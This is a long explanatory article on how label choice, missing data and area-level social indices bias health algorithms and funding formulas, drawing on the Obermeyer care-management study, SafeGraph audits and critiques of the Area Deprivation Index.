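The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

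The score was well calibrated as a prediction of spending for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

At the 97th percentile of scores, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while white patients had 3.8. Clinical and laboratory measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

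Both sets of results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, or $1,144 less when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. A simple average would not have shown this gap, because Black patients in the sample had more illnesses and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

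The spending gap is the study's most important evidence, because unequal health at equal scores can arise without label bias. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active illnesses and white patients 1.2. When one group is sicker overall, it will also be sicker at a given score if the score measures sickness with random error, because more of its members with middling scores are very sick people whose sickness was underestimated. But random error would not make spending lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of illnesses, and if anything would make it higher.

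Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a white one. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many received care late.

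### How an accurate model picks the wrong people

In an invented example, two groups of 100 people are equally healthy. In each group, 10 people have five chronic illnesses, 10 have four, and 80 have three or fewer. One group has good access to care, which costs $2,000 a year per illness for each person. The other has poor access, and the figure is $1,600. A programme with 30 places uses a model to admit the people with the highest predicted costs, and the model predicts everyone's costs exactly.

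| Access to care | Illnesses | Predicted and actual cost | People | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | $10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Good | 4 | $8,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor | 5 | $8,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor | 4 | $6,400 | 10 | 0 |
| Either | 3 or fewer | $6,000 or less | 160 | 0 |

The group with good access gets 20 places and the group with poor access gets 10. People need four illnesses to get in if they have good access and five if they have poor access. If the programme ranked people by illness instead, it would admit all 20 people with five illnesses and fill the last 10 places from the 20 people with four, so each group would get about 15 places.

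The model still passes the usual fairness tests. It predicts cost exactly, so it is calibrated in both groups, and it also satisfies equalized odds if the label is whether a person costs at least $8,000. An auditor would have to compare the scores with some other measure of health to notice anything wrong.

### What a better label achieved

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation shows that the gap was large, but it is a poor forecast of what a new model would do because it adds only Black patients, although some white patients below the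 threshold were presumably also sicker than some patients above it.

Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows the patients each model put in the top 3% of risk and their share of the whole test group's spending and illness. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

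| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. As expected, the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, but they accounted for almost as much of the avoidable costs, which care management is supposed to reduce. A health system that wants only to save money would therefore have little reason to predict total cost and good reason to predict avoidable costs.

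The illness label is also imperfect because it omits illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, even 26.7% may be too low.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the algorithm, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label, an index that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was still an experiment when the study came out, and the reduction was calculated from scores in a dataset, so it does not measure how many more Black patients got help.

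Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they hardly corrected the bias in the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Hospital relief based on past revenue

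A payment formula, like a model, can misstate who is in need. In 2020 the American government began paying hospitals and other providers to help them through the Covid-19 pandemic. The fund eventually reached $178 billion, and Congress gave the health department broad discretion over how to divide it, according to *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (2025). The department distributed much of the money according to hospitals' past revenue. If relief is 2% of revenue, a hospital that earned $200 million gets $4 million and one that earned $100 million gets $2 million, even if both treat the same number of Covid patients.

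Kakani, Chandra, Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied Covid-19 hospital funding across counties in 2020. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*, Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis and so bring hospitals less revenue. Among counties with the same level of funding, those with a high share of Black residents had greater Covid-related needs. The difference was largest among the counties that received the most money per person.

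BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities* reports that counties with more Black residents received more money overall, partly because of grants to areas with severe outbreaks, but less than their case numbers, residents' health and hospitals' finances would have justified.

This evidence is weaker than that for the care-management score. According to the television station KVIA, Kakani's team used 2015 cost reports to project how much relief hospitals would receive. Comparing counties at equal funding also raises the problem of random error again. If counties with many Black residents have greater needs on average, they will tend to have greater needs at any given level of funding, even if the formula has no racial bias. The lower revenue per diagnosis is better evidence that the formula itself was at fault.

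A 2021 study described by Fierce Healthcare found that, without the relief grants for hospitals with many Covid patients, hospitals treating many Black residents would have received substantially less than others. Those grants counted cases directly, so they offset some of the harm from using revenue. However, *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that the grants favoured not only hospitals with more cases but also academic hospitals that had more assets before the pandemic.

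In *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General found a disparity in targeted payments to hospitals that affected Hispanic residents. Areas with many Black residents sometimes received more money, and funding was not associated with poverty. A formula that followed need would probably have favoured poorer areas, where fewer patients can pay their bills.

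The fault also affects permanent programmes. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers for older and poorer Americans, pay hospitals $24 billion a year to support care for low-income patients. Schpero and Chatterjee (2022), in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*, point out that these payments depend largely on how much care low-income patients use. TechTarget reports that counties with the highest proportions of Black residents received $52 per resident in these payments from Medicaid, compared with $20 elsewhere. Yet the researchers found that, among counties with equal Medicare payments, the uninsured share of residents was 2.5 percentage points higher in the disproportionately Black counties.

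### Have health systems stopped predicting cost?

In February 2024, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a United States Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He gave no figures, and outsiders can seldom check a proprietary algorithm.

In the same testimony, Obermeyer argued that the problem extends beyond race. Health spending is also lower for poorer, rural and less educated patients than for equally sick patients with better access to care, so a cost label will understate their needs too. He saw a similar danger in software that insurers use to deny claims. If developers train it on past decisions that were unjust to some patients, it will repeat the injustice on a larger scale.

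Obermeyer proposed a rule for public insurance programmes that would bar developers from marketing an algorithm that predicts cost as a predictor of "health risks" or "health needs". Anyone could still use a cost score, but a hospital would know what it was buying. Another advantage of the rule is that a buyer can check an algorithm's predictions without seeing its code.

Checking a tool's predictions requires data on the people it will be used for. In 2025 Obermeyer told a House committee that most current tools are built from data on people who live near a few academic medical centres, and that evaluations should use data representing the whole population (*Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*). He disclosed a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms. His argument still holds, because a tool's accuracy in Boston is weak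 evidence of its accuracy in rural Montana.

Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist adds that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

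### Checking phone data against voter rolls

Changing the label does not help people who are missing from the data. This is a particular problem with person-generated data, the records that people produce by using phones, apps and other devices. If coverage, the share of people or visits that such data capture, is lower for one group, the data will understate that group's size and activity.

During the pandemic, health agencies relied heavily on a dataset from the company SafeGraph, which counted visits to more than six million places using location data from about 47 million devices. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to study social distancing, and Los Angeles and several other cities used it to make Covid policy. The data came from people who had allowed an app to track their location, but SafeGraph did not disclose which apps.

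SafeGraph had examined its own coverage and judged it good. It estimated where each device's owner lived and assumed that owners resembled their neighbours. That assumption is a form of the ecological fallacy, since people with tracked phones may differ from others in their neighbourhood.

Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, used election records as a better check on SafeGraph's data. Nobody knows how many people visit a typical café or how old they are, but officials record everyone who votes in person. The researchers compared records of 539,607 people who voted at 558 polling places in North Carolina in November 2018, including their ages and races, with the number of devices SafeGraph counted at the same buildings.

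Some of those devices belonged to people who were not there to vote. Coston and colleagues estimated how many by averaging the counts from the day before and the day after, then subtracted that average from the election-day count. They divided the remaining devices by the number of voters to get the building's coverage. A building with 60 devices on election day, an average of 20 on the adjacent days, and 1,000 voters would have 4% coverage.

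Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65, with a rank correlation of −0.14, and where more were non-white, with a correlation of −0.11. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1, so these relationships are weak. They could also reflect differences between the buildings where people vote, if, for example, younger people vote at busy community centres and older people at quiet fire stations. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays with the same voter data. A pattern caused by the buildings should also appear on ordinary days, but the correlations were more strongly negative on election day than on any of the other days.

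Polling places with younger voters also tended to have more non-white voters. Because coverage was better for younger voters and worse for non-white voters, the effects of age and race partly masked each other. Coverage was lowest at places whose voters were both older and non-white.

Coston and colleagues then simulated an agency that shares out supplies such as masks according to the number of visits. They divided the polling places into four groups and compared the shares based on phone data with those based on actual voters.

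| Voters at the polling place | Share using phone data | Share using voter counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Places with older, non-white voters would have received over a third less than their share, even though the disease was especially dangerous for older people and had hit minority communities hard. The differences in the table are based on unrounded shares, and only those in the first and last rows were statistically significant.

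The phone data were also very noisy. Where SafeGraph counted 20 extra devices on election day, the actual number of voters ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300. An agency choosing between two neighbourhoods could therefore make a serious mistake even if coverage were equal on average.

The audit describes places, so it does not prove that an older or non-white person was less likely to appear in the data. Rural areas, for instance, may have older residents and worse phone reception. This distinction matters little to an agency distributing masks by place, since underrepresented places receive too few either way. Smartphone ownership could explain much of the difference by age, because in 2019 53% of Americans over 65 owned a smartphone, compared with 96% of those under 30. It can't explain much of the difference by race, since ownership was 82% among white Americans and 79% among Black Americans.

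### When both the forecast and the case count are wrong

Researchers also used SafeGraph data to forecast Covid cases. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2022), in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, tested whether such forecasts were equally accurate across US counties in 2020. They built two common kinds of model, a linear regression and a time-series model, each using past cases and data on travel between counties. On average, next-day forecasts were off by 10–20% and week-ahead forecasts by 30–40%.

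Both models made larger errors in counties that were poorer, older, more rural or less educated. Errors correlated most strongly with how rural a county was, but the rank correlation was only about 0.2 for next-day forecasts, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in counties' error rankings. Most of the other correlations were around 0.1. Erfani and Frias-Martinez also suggest that the models did worse for Black and non-white communities, but race was not among the characteristics they tested.

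They attribute the pattern partly to the phone data, because two different models showed it. That is plausible but unproven. Both models used the same phone data, so the test can't show whether forecasts without it would have been fairer. Percentage errors also tend to be larger in small counties, where forecasting three cases instead of two is an error of 50%, so rural counties would probably have had larger errors even with perfect data on travel.

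Erfani and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that the way health agencies collect case data is another possible cause. A confirmed case requires an infection and a test. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 infections in a week, but the first has enough tests to confirm 500 of them and the second confirms only 200. A model that forecasts 500 cases in the first county and 200 in the second gets a perfect score in both. An agency that sends help in proportion to those forecasts will give the second county less than half as much for the same number of infections.

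A model that forecast 500 cases in both counties would be closer to the truth but would look worse, because its measured error in the second county would be 150%. Confirmed cases therefore have the same fault as medical spending, because they depend on access to care as well as illness. Testing a random sample of residents would provide a better standard, since the results would not depend on who seeks a test, but it is too expensive to do in every county every week.

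### Correcting data that miss people

Analysts can correct for uneven coverage by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If older people are 20% of the population but own only 10% of the phones in the data, an analyst can count each older person's phone twice. Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys*, report that this method, called post-stratification, is the most widely used correction, but that many studies of the pandemic did not apply it or anything similar, so readers should treat those studies' findings with caution.

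Phone data can misrepresent what people do even when they cover the right mix of people. Apps record some activities more than others, and phones may send fewer signals indoors or when the battery is low. Sanchez and colleagues corrected for this with the American Time Use Survey, in which a representative sample report everything they did in a day. They compared the survey with data from 1.8 million devices in 11 cities, separately for each hour, income group and type of place. If the survey showed that one income group spent twice as much time in gyms at noon as the phone data did, they doubled that group's recorded gym time for that hour.

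On average, the correction changed estimates of income segregation very little. These estimates run from 0, where a place's visitors come equally from four income groups, to 1, where they all come from one. The average change was 0.003 for food establishments, 0.008 for grocery shops and 0.02 for gyms. Individual places could change much more, and one food establishment in Boston went from 0.55 to 0.73 at noon. Estimates were least stable for less common types of place and for quiet hours.

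These results are more reassuring for studies of whole cities than for decisions about single places. They also concern segregation, and an error that hardly affects measured segregation might still matter for forecasting a disease. The survey had only 2,502 respondents across the 11 cities, which is few for this level of detail, so some of the changes may reflect chance in the survey rather than errors in the phone data.

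Weighting relies on the people in the data resembling those who are missing. Older people with smartphones may well go out more than those without, and counting their phones twice would then exaggerate how much older people move around. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of a group that has no phones in the data.

### What social variables can and can't repair

Social variables can help correct for uneven coverage if there is a reliable count to compare with. In the North Carolina study, an agency that knew the age and racial make-up of each polling place could have adjusted the phone counts upwards where coverage was poor. The adjustment would have been rough, because a regression that combined the phone data with age and race explained only about 20% of the variation in how polling places ranked by turnout.

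Adding social variables can make matters worse when the label is biased. If the model for the invented programme with 30 places uses only the number of illnesses each person has, its best prediction of cost is $9,000 for someone with five illnesses and $7,200 for someone with four, each midway between the two groups' costs. The model therefore ranks people by number of illnesses, and each group gets about 15 places.

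The developer now adds a social variable, such as distance to the nearest clinic, that reveals who has poor access to care. The model then predicts cost exactly, and the group with poor access gets 10 places instead of 15. The new model would do better on a calibration test, because the simpler one overestimated the costs of people with poor access. The real care-management algorithm did not need such a variable, since patients' past spending already showed who had received little care.

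Developers can also constrain a spending model so that it does not predict too little spending for chosen groups, but the label is still wrong, and adding variables only makes the model better at predicting spending. Distance to a clinic could lower a person's score in such a model. If the developer changed the label to future illness, distance could instead raise the score, because people who live far away may get treatment late and deteriorate sooner.

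## How are social and environmental conditions measured and entered into a model?

A developer who wants a health model to reflect social conditions has to choose which conditions to include, whether to measure them for the person or the place, how large an area to use, what date the data should come from, and how to link the data to patients' records. Each choice can change who gets a high score.

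*Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* (Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, 2025) examines these choices for the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts the risk that someone with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. The equation's four inputs are age, sex, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and the amount of protein in the urine (Major, Shepherd and colleagues, 2019, *The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease*), none of which describes where or how the patient lives.

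### Choosing the condition

Foryciarz and colleagues begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In theirs, an area's income, segregation and resources affect residents' access to healthcare, healthy food and safe places to exercise. That access affects residents' treatment, diet and activity, which in turn affect how quickly their kidney disease gets worse. Health records contain little of this information, so the researchers next look for published measures to fill the gaps.

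They choose two. The Social Deprivation Index (SDI) scores areas on poverty, housing and similar measures. The Index of Concentration at the Extremes (ICE) compares the numbers of rich white and poor non-white residents:

ICE = (A − P) / T

Here A is the number of white residents with incomes in the top fifth nationally, P is the number of non-white residents with incomes in the bottom fifth, and T is the total population. An area of 4,000 people with 1,000 in the first group and 200 in the second scores 0.2. A score of zero is ambiguous, because an area with 1,500 people in each group gets the same score as an area with nobody in either. Among the primary care patients in the study, areas with ICE scores near zero had SDI scores across the whole range.

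The two indices are still strongly correlated (−0.83) in these patients' areas. Foryciarz and colleagues see an advantage in using both, because the SDI covers housing and transport while ICE captures segregation. But a model can't reliably separate the effects of two strongly correlated inputs, so a developer should not treat the weights it learns as evidence of what causes kidney failure.

The clinical inputs to the kidney failure risk equation already reflect some deprivation. *Analysis of the kidney failure risk equation implementation in routine clinical practice* reports that, among patients in Scotland, 10.9% of those in the most deprived areas had a predicted risk above 20%, compared with 7.2% in the least deprived.

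Foryciarz and colleagues also ask whether a social input would reinforce unjust care. Suppose the training data record kidney failure only when a patient starts dialysis or gets a transplant. A patient in a deprived area who dies before getting either would be recorded as not having kidney failure, and the model could learn that deprivation lowers the risk. Foryciarz and colleagues do not refit the equation, so they do not establish whether the two indices would improve its predictions.

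### Building a deprivation index

Most American indices draw on the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey because few other surveys are large enough to describe small areas. Three indices are especially common in health research. The epidemiologist Gopal Singh published the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) in 2003, and the University of Wisconsin now distributes a version through its Neighborhood Atlas website. Two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (CDC/ATSDR), designed the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) for disaster planning. The Robert Graham Center, a policy institute for family medicine, produces the Social Deprivation Index (SDI).

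| | ADI (Atlas version) | SVI | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 17, on income, education, work and housing | 16, including age, disability, English and minority status | 7, on poverty, schooling, work, housing, cars and single parents |
| Weights | Calculated from 1990 census data | Equal for every measure | Calculated by factor analysis |
| Common scale before adding up? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest area | Block group (600–3,000 people) | Tract (about 1,200–8,000 people) | Tract |
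| Includes race? | No | Yes | No |

The SVI is the simplest to calculate. CDC/ATSDR rank every tract on each of 16 measures, from 0 for the least vulnerable to 1 for the most, then add up the ranks and rank the totals. The measures fall into four themes. Three themes contain five measures each, but racial and ethnic minority status contains only one, so it makes up a sixteenth of the total. CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* nevertheless describes the themes as equally weighted.

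To build the SDI, researchers started with 14 candidate measures and used factor analysis, which estimates an underlying quantity that explains why several measures rise and fall together. Each measure's loading is its correlation with that quantity. According to the Robert Graham Center's *Social deprivation index (SDI)* (2026), the researchers kept only measures with loadings above 0.60, which excluded the percentage of Black residents. Because the SVI includes racial composition, a developer who switches from the SDI to the SVI adds that information to the model, possibly without noticing.

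The same measure can also mean different things in different places. In *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas*, an interview published by the University of Michigan School of Public Health, researchers Hannah Lang and Kimberly Rollings give the example of not having a car. In the countryside it may mean that someone can't reach a doctor, but in a large city it may only mean that the buses are good. All three indices count it as a disadvantage everywhere.

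### When house prices dominate

The Atlas version of the ADI has a serious fault. It applies Singh's weights to raw values, but the weights are meant for standardised measures, which express each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The Atlas therefore combines house prices in the hundreds of thousands of dollars with poverty rates between 0 and 1 without putting them on a common scale.

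Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index from the survey data and matched its published rankings almost perfectly. He then worked out how much each measure contributed to the score of an illustrative area near the deprived end of the scale. Median home value accounted for 64.1% and median income for 34.7%, which left 1.2% for the other 15 measures combined. In practice, the index comes down to one line:

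score = −0.0977 × median income − 0.0688 × median home value

A higher score (closer to zero) indicates more deprivation. The weight for the poverty rate is 0.0977, the same size as the weight for a dollar of median income. If everyone in a neighbourhood fell into poverty, the poverty measure would therefore change the neighbourhood's score by as much as a one-dollar fall in median income.

For example, a city neighbourhood might have mostly renters, a median income of $30,000, and a few owner-occupied homes worth $600,000 each. It would score about −44,200. A rural area with a median income of $45,000 and homes worth $90,000 would score about −10,600, so the index would rank the rural area as far more deprived even though its median income is 50% higher.

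Standardising the measures in a deprivation index can change how it ranks real areas. The Atlas places nearly all of Washington, DC, among the least deprived 30% of areas in the country. When Petterson standardised the measures, 16% of the city's block groups were at or above the 85th percentile for deprivation. Lang and Rollings found that standardising the ADI's measures reduced its disagreement with the SVI over which communities to prioritise from 13.1% to 3.0%.

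The index's makers defend it by pointing to how widely researchers have used it. They republished their reply to critics as the Center for Health Disparities Research's *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* (2024). "Social exposome" is their term for the social influences on a person's biology. The Center's *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* now counts more than 2,500 papers that have used the index. Petterson answers that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation correlates with health, because such measures correlate with one another. His point is sound, since an index can predict health well across the country and still misrank poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities.

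Breslau, Martin and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 indices for the US health department in *Landscape of Area-Level Deprivation Measures and Other Approaches*, before this criticism became widely known. The office that commissioned the review found none of them ideal but recommended the ADI and the SDI as the best available for immediate use. Stanford researchers have since published a corrected version of the ADI, the *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)*. It standardises the measures, recalculates the weights for each release and replaces outdated items, counting homes without internet access instead of homes without a telephone.

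### Measuring the person or the place

In *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025) compared eight area indices, most of them at two geographic sizes, with individual measures of education, household poverty and occupation. They analysed about 2.8 million patients from 947 primary care practices, linking health records from 2019–2021 to death records and to individual answers from the American Community Survey. They fitted a separate model for each measure and each of four outcomes, for a total of 72 models.

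The area indices generally predicted high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease better than the individual measures did. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways*, written by two members of the team, reports that patients in the most deprived areas were in some cases more than twice as likely to have these illnesses as those in the least deprived. Patients' own education and poverty predicted deaths better than the area indices did.

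Two problems with the data make it hard to conclude that place matters more than personal circumstances for chronic illness. First, the individual survey answers came from any year between 2005 and 2022, while the area data covered 2016–2020, so a patient's recorded poverty could be more than a decade out of date. Second, diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor. If poorer patients are more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes, the link between poverty and recorded diabetes will look weaker than it is. Death records don't have this problem. Missed diagnoses would also weaken the results for deprived areas, so they can explain only part of the difference between the area and individual results.

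Both versions of the ADI did well overall, but the Atlas version failed to predict high blood pressure in small towns and rural areas. Singh's original version, which uses standardised measures, was the most consistent area index across groups and places. House prices are evidently a useful guide to health in cities but a poor one in the countryside.

Correlations between area and individual measures were 0.11 to 0.33, so a neighbourhood's score is a weak predictor of any one resident's circumstances. Two other studies tested this by asking patients about their needs.

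Bensken, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks*, tested whether the ADI, the SDI and a third index could predict which patients had problems such as hunger, unstable housing or lack of transport. Community health centres had asked 244,155 patients about such problems, and about a quarter reported at least one. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the three indices scored 0.47 to 0.49. The SDI classified 68% of patients correctly, but predicting that no patient had a problem would have been correct for 75%.

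This study probably makes the indices look worse than they are. More than half of the health centres' patients were at or below the poverty line, so differences between neighbourhoods were harder to detect. The centres also asked different questions in different ways. Bensken and colleagues estimated that differences between health systems accounted for 38% of the variation in who reported a problem, even after adjusting for patients' characteristics.

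Schultz, Linhares and colleagues (2025), in *Neighborhood- and Patient-Level Socioecological Determinants of Health Assessed Before Major Surgery*, used a single questionnaire and trained interviewers. They invited 345 patients awaiting major surgery at two hospitals, and 234 took part. The AUC for identifying the quarter of patients with the most social problems was 0.667 for the Social Vulnerability Index and 0.626 for the Area Deprivation Index. Both values are better than chance but too low for deciding which patients need help. The sample was also small and 92% white.

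Data collected by asking patients are also incomplete. Only 18% of patients in the health-centre network had a recent screening, and the rate varied from 0% to 95% between health systems. If a developer codes patients whom nobody asked as having no problems, the model will treat them the same as patients who were asked and reported none. A separate "not asked" category avoids that mistake.

A model can use neighbourhood scores as facts about an area, and they can help to predict illness. But they are a poor guide to which residents are short of food, so a clinic that wants to know which patients lack food or transport has to ask them.

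### Size, date and address

An average for a large area can hide differences within it. If one neighbourhood has a poverty rate of 5% and the next has 35%, a county average of 20% describes neither. Estimates for small areas are less precise because the survey reaches few people in each. Petterson found that in the block groups with the fewest homeowners, the average margin of error for median home value was $105,418. Limburg and colleagues got similar results with block groups and the larger tracts, which suggests that the choice between these two sizes matters less than the choice of index. Foryciarz and colleagues use tracts for their kidney example.

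The right year of data to use depends on how quickly a social or environmental condition affects health. Kidney disease develops slowly, so a patient's neighbourhood decades ago may matter. Foryciarz and colleagues choose 2020 data, suggesting that current access to care may matter more once the disease is advanced, which is when doctors use the equation. Published indices are always somewhat out of date. The 2022 Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) combines survey answers from 2018 to 2022, so a model that uses it in 2026 relies on answers four to eight years old.

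Scores from different years are not directly comparable. CDC/ATSDR's *Data & Documentation Download* warns that each release ranks areas only against others in the same year. A neighbourhood can therefore become richer and still move up the deprivation ranking if others become richer faster. The document also warns that the Census Bureau redraws many tract boundaries every ten years.

To link an index to a health record, software converts the patient's address into map coordinates, finds the tract that contains them and copies that tract's score into the record. The health-centre study excluded about 5% of patients because they had no usable address or no matching score. Homeless people, whose circumstances are among those that matter most, are especially likely to be missing at this step. Postcodes are easier to get, but American ZIP codes are mail delivery routes without fixed boundaries,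 so researchers use the Census Bureau's approximations of them.

### Lead in Chicago's houses

For some environmental hazards, even a small neighbourhood is too large a unit of measurement. Lead poisoning in children often comes from old paint, and one flat may be dangerous while the building next door is safe. Cities have usually inspected a home only after a child's blood test showed high lead levels, which can protect later residents but is too late to prevent that child's exposure.

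Potash, Brew and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Modeling for Public Health*, worked with Chicago's health department on a model to identify at-risk children before they were poisoned by lead. They combined two decades of blood tests and home inspections with property assessments and census data. Most of these inputs described the child's address, so two children in the same census tract could get very different scores.

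*Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning* (Potash, Ghani and colleagues, 2020) tested a later version on 6,812 children born in 2013 whose families used a nutrition programme for people on low incomes. Half of the children lived in buildings from 1919 or earlier. Of the 5% of children with the highest scores, 15.5% later had high blood lead levels, compared with 7.8% of the top 5% in a simpler model. But the later version's top 5% included only about one in six of all the children who developed high levels, so inspecting only the homes of that 5% would have missed most cases.

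A model that predicts lead poisoning in children must use only data from before the date of each child's prediction. An inspection often follows a high blood lead test, so if the developer ignores the order of events, the model will "predict" a poisoning from an inspection that the poisoning prompted.

Lead records, like Covid case counts, depend on testing, so a building may have no history of lead only because no child who lived there was ever tested. The building's age is a useful check because it doesn't depend on testing.

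### Where nobody measures the air

Official air pollution monitors are expensive, and most American counties have none for fine particles. Researchers estimate pollution between monitors from satellite images, traffic, weather and the nearest readings, and these estimates tend to be less accurate where monitors are sparse.

Suppose each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air leads to 2 more asthma admissions per 1,000 children. Two districts have 12 micrograms. One has a monitor that measures this correctly. The other is beside a motorway, far from any monitor, and its level is estimated at 8 from readings in cleaner places. A model with the correct effect of pollution will predict 8 too few admissions per 1,000 children in the second district. If districts without monitors are often poor, the model will underestimate risk in poor districts even though it applies the same pollution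 effect everywhere.

Random errors also cause harm. When estimates scatter evenly around the truth, a simple regression learns an effect that is too small:

learned effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

If the variance of the measurement errors equals the variance of true pollution between districts, the model learns half of the true effect. A single model trained on both well-monitored and poorly monitored districts learns a compromise that fits neither. Comparing the model's prediction errors by distance from the nearest monitor would help reveal the problem, provided that the health outcomes are reliable in both kinds of district.

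Some indices combine pollution with social conditions. CDC/ATSDR's *Technical Documentation for the 2024 Environmental Justice Index* (2024) describes one with separate modules for environmental burden, social vulnerability and health vulnerability. Developers predicting illness should consider leaving out the health module, because it counts illness that residents already have.

### Culture, clinical notes and photographs

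These indices barely measure culture. Breslau and colleagues group it with race and ethnicity, and give language, country of birth and acculturation (how far immigrants have adopted the habits of their new country) as examples. The SVI's closest measure is the share of residents who speak English less than well. That is a reasonable guide to who may struggle in an English-speaking clinic, but it doesn't measure diet, family support or attitudes to medicine.

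Data on culture are lacking partly because the American Community Survey asks about language and birthplace but not about beliefs or customs, and no other survey covers every small area. Unlike poverty, culture also doesn't fit on a scale from less to more. An area average would be especially misleading for culture, since neighbours from the same country can differ in religion, diet and how long ago they arrived. When culture matters to health, race or ethnicity often serves as its proxy.

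Clinical notes can supply some facts about individuals that surveys and forms leave out. For example, a doctor may write that a patient sleeps in a car without entering a code for homelessness. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health in electronic health records* (2024), Guevara, Chen and colleagues trained language models to find such remarks. The models identified 93.8% of patients with social problems in their notes, while diagnostic codes captured 2.0%, but models can't find problems that a doctor didn't ask about or record.

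Images can help describe places between surveys. *Using deep learning and Google Street View to estimate the demographic makeup of neighborhoods across the United States* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017) estimates income, education and race from the makes and models of parked cars. Such estimates are proxies for survey answers and inherit the surveys' errors. They may also fail where the link between cars and income is different, such as in a city where rich people take the train.

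### Which American data are still available?

Since January 2025 the US government has withdrawn several of these sources and restored some of them. The SVI disappeared from the web early that year. In a lawsuit that Doctors for America and others brought in Washington, DC, a court ordered federal agencies to restore pages, and *Federal Judge Rules FDA, CDC Must Restore Health Websites* lists the SVI among them. The SVI is online again, with editions up to 2022 and a correction dated January 2026. Stobbe later reported in *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites* that 167 of the websites at issue in that case were back and 33 were still under review. Federal officials settled a similar lawsuit by agreeing to restore health pages and data. The City of San Francisco's *Federal government restores access to critical public health data* lists social vulnerability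 and environmental justice among the subjects of the restored material.

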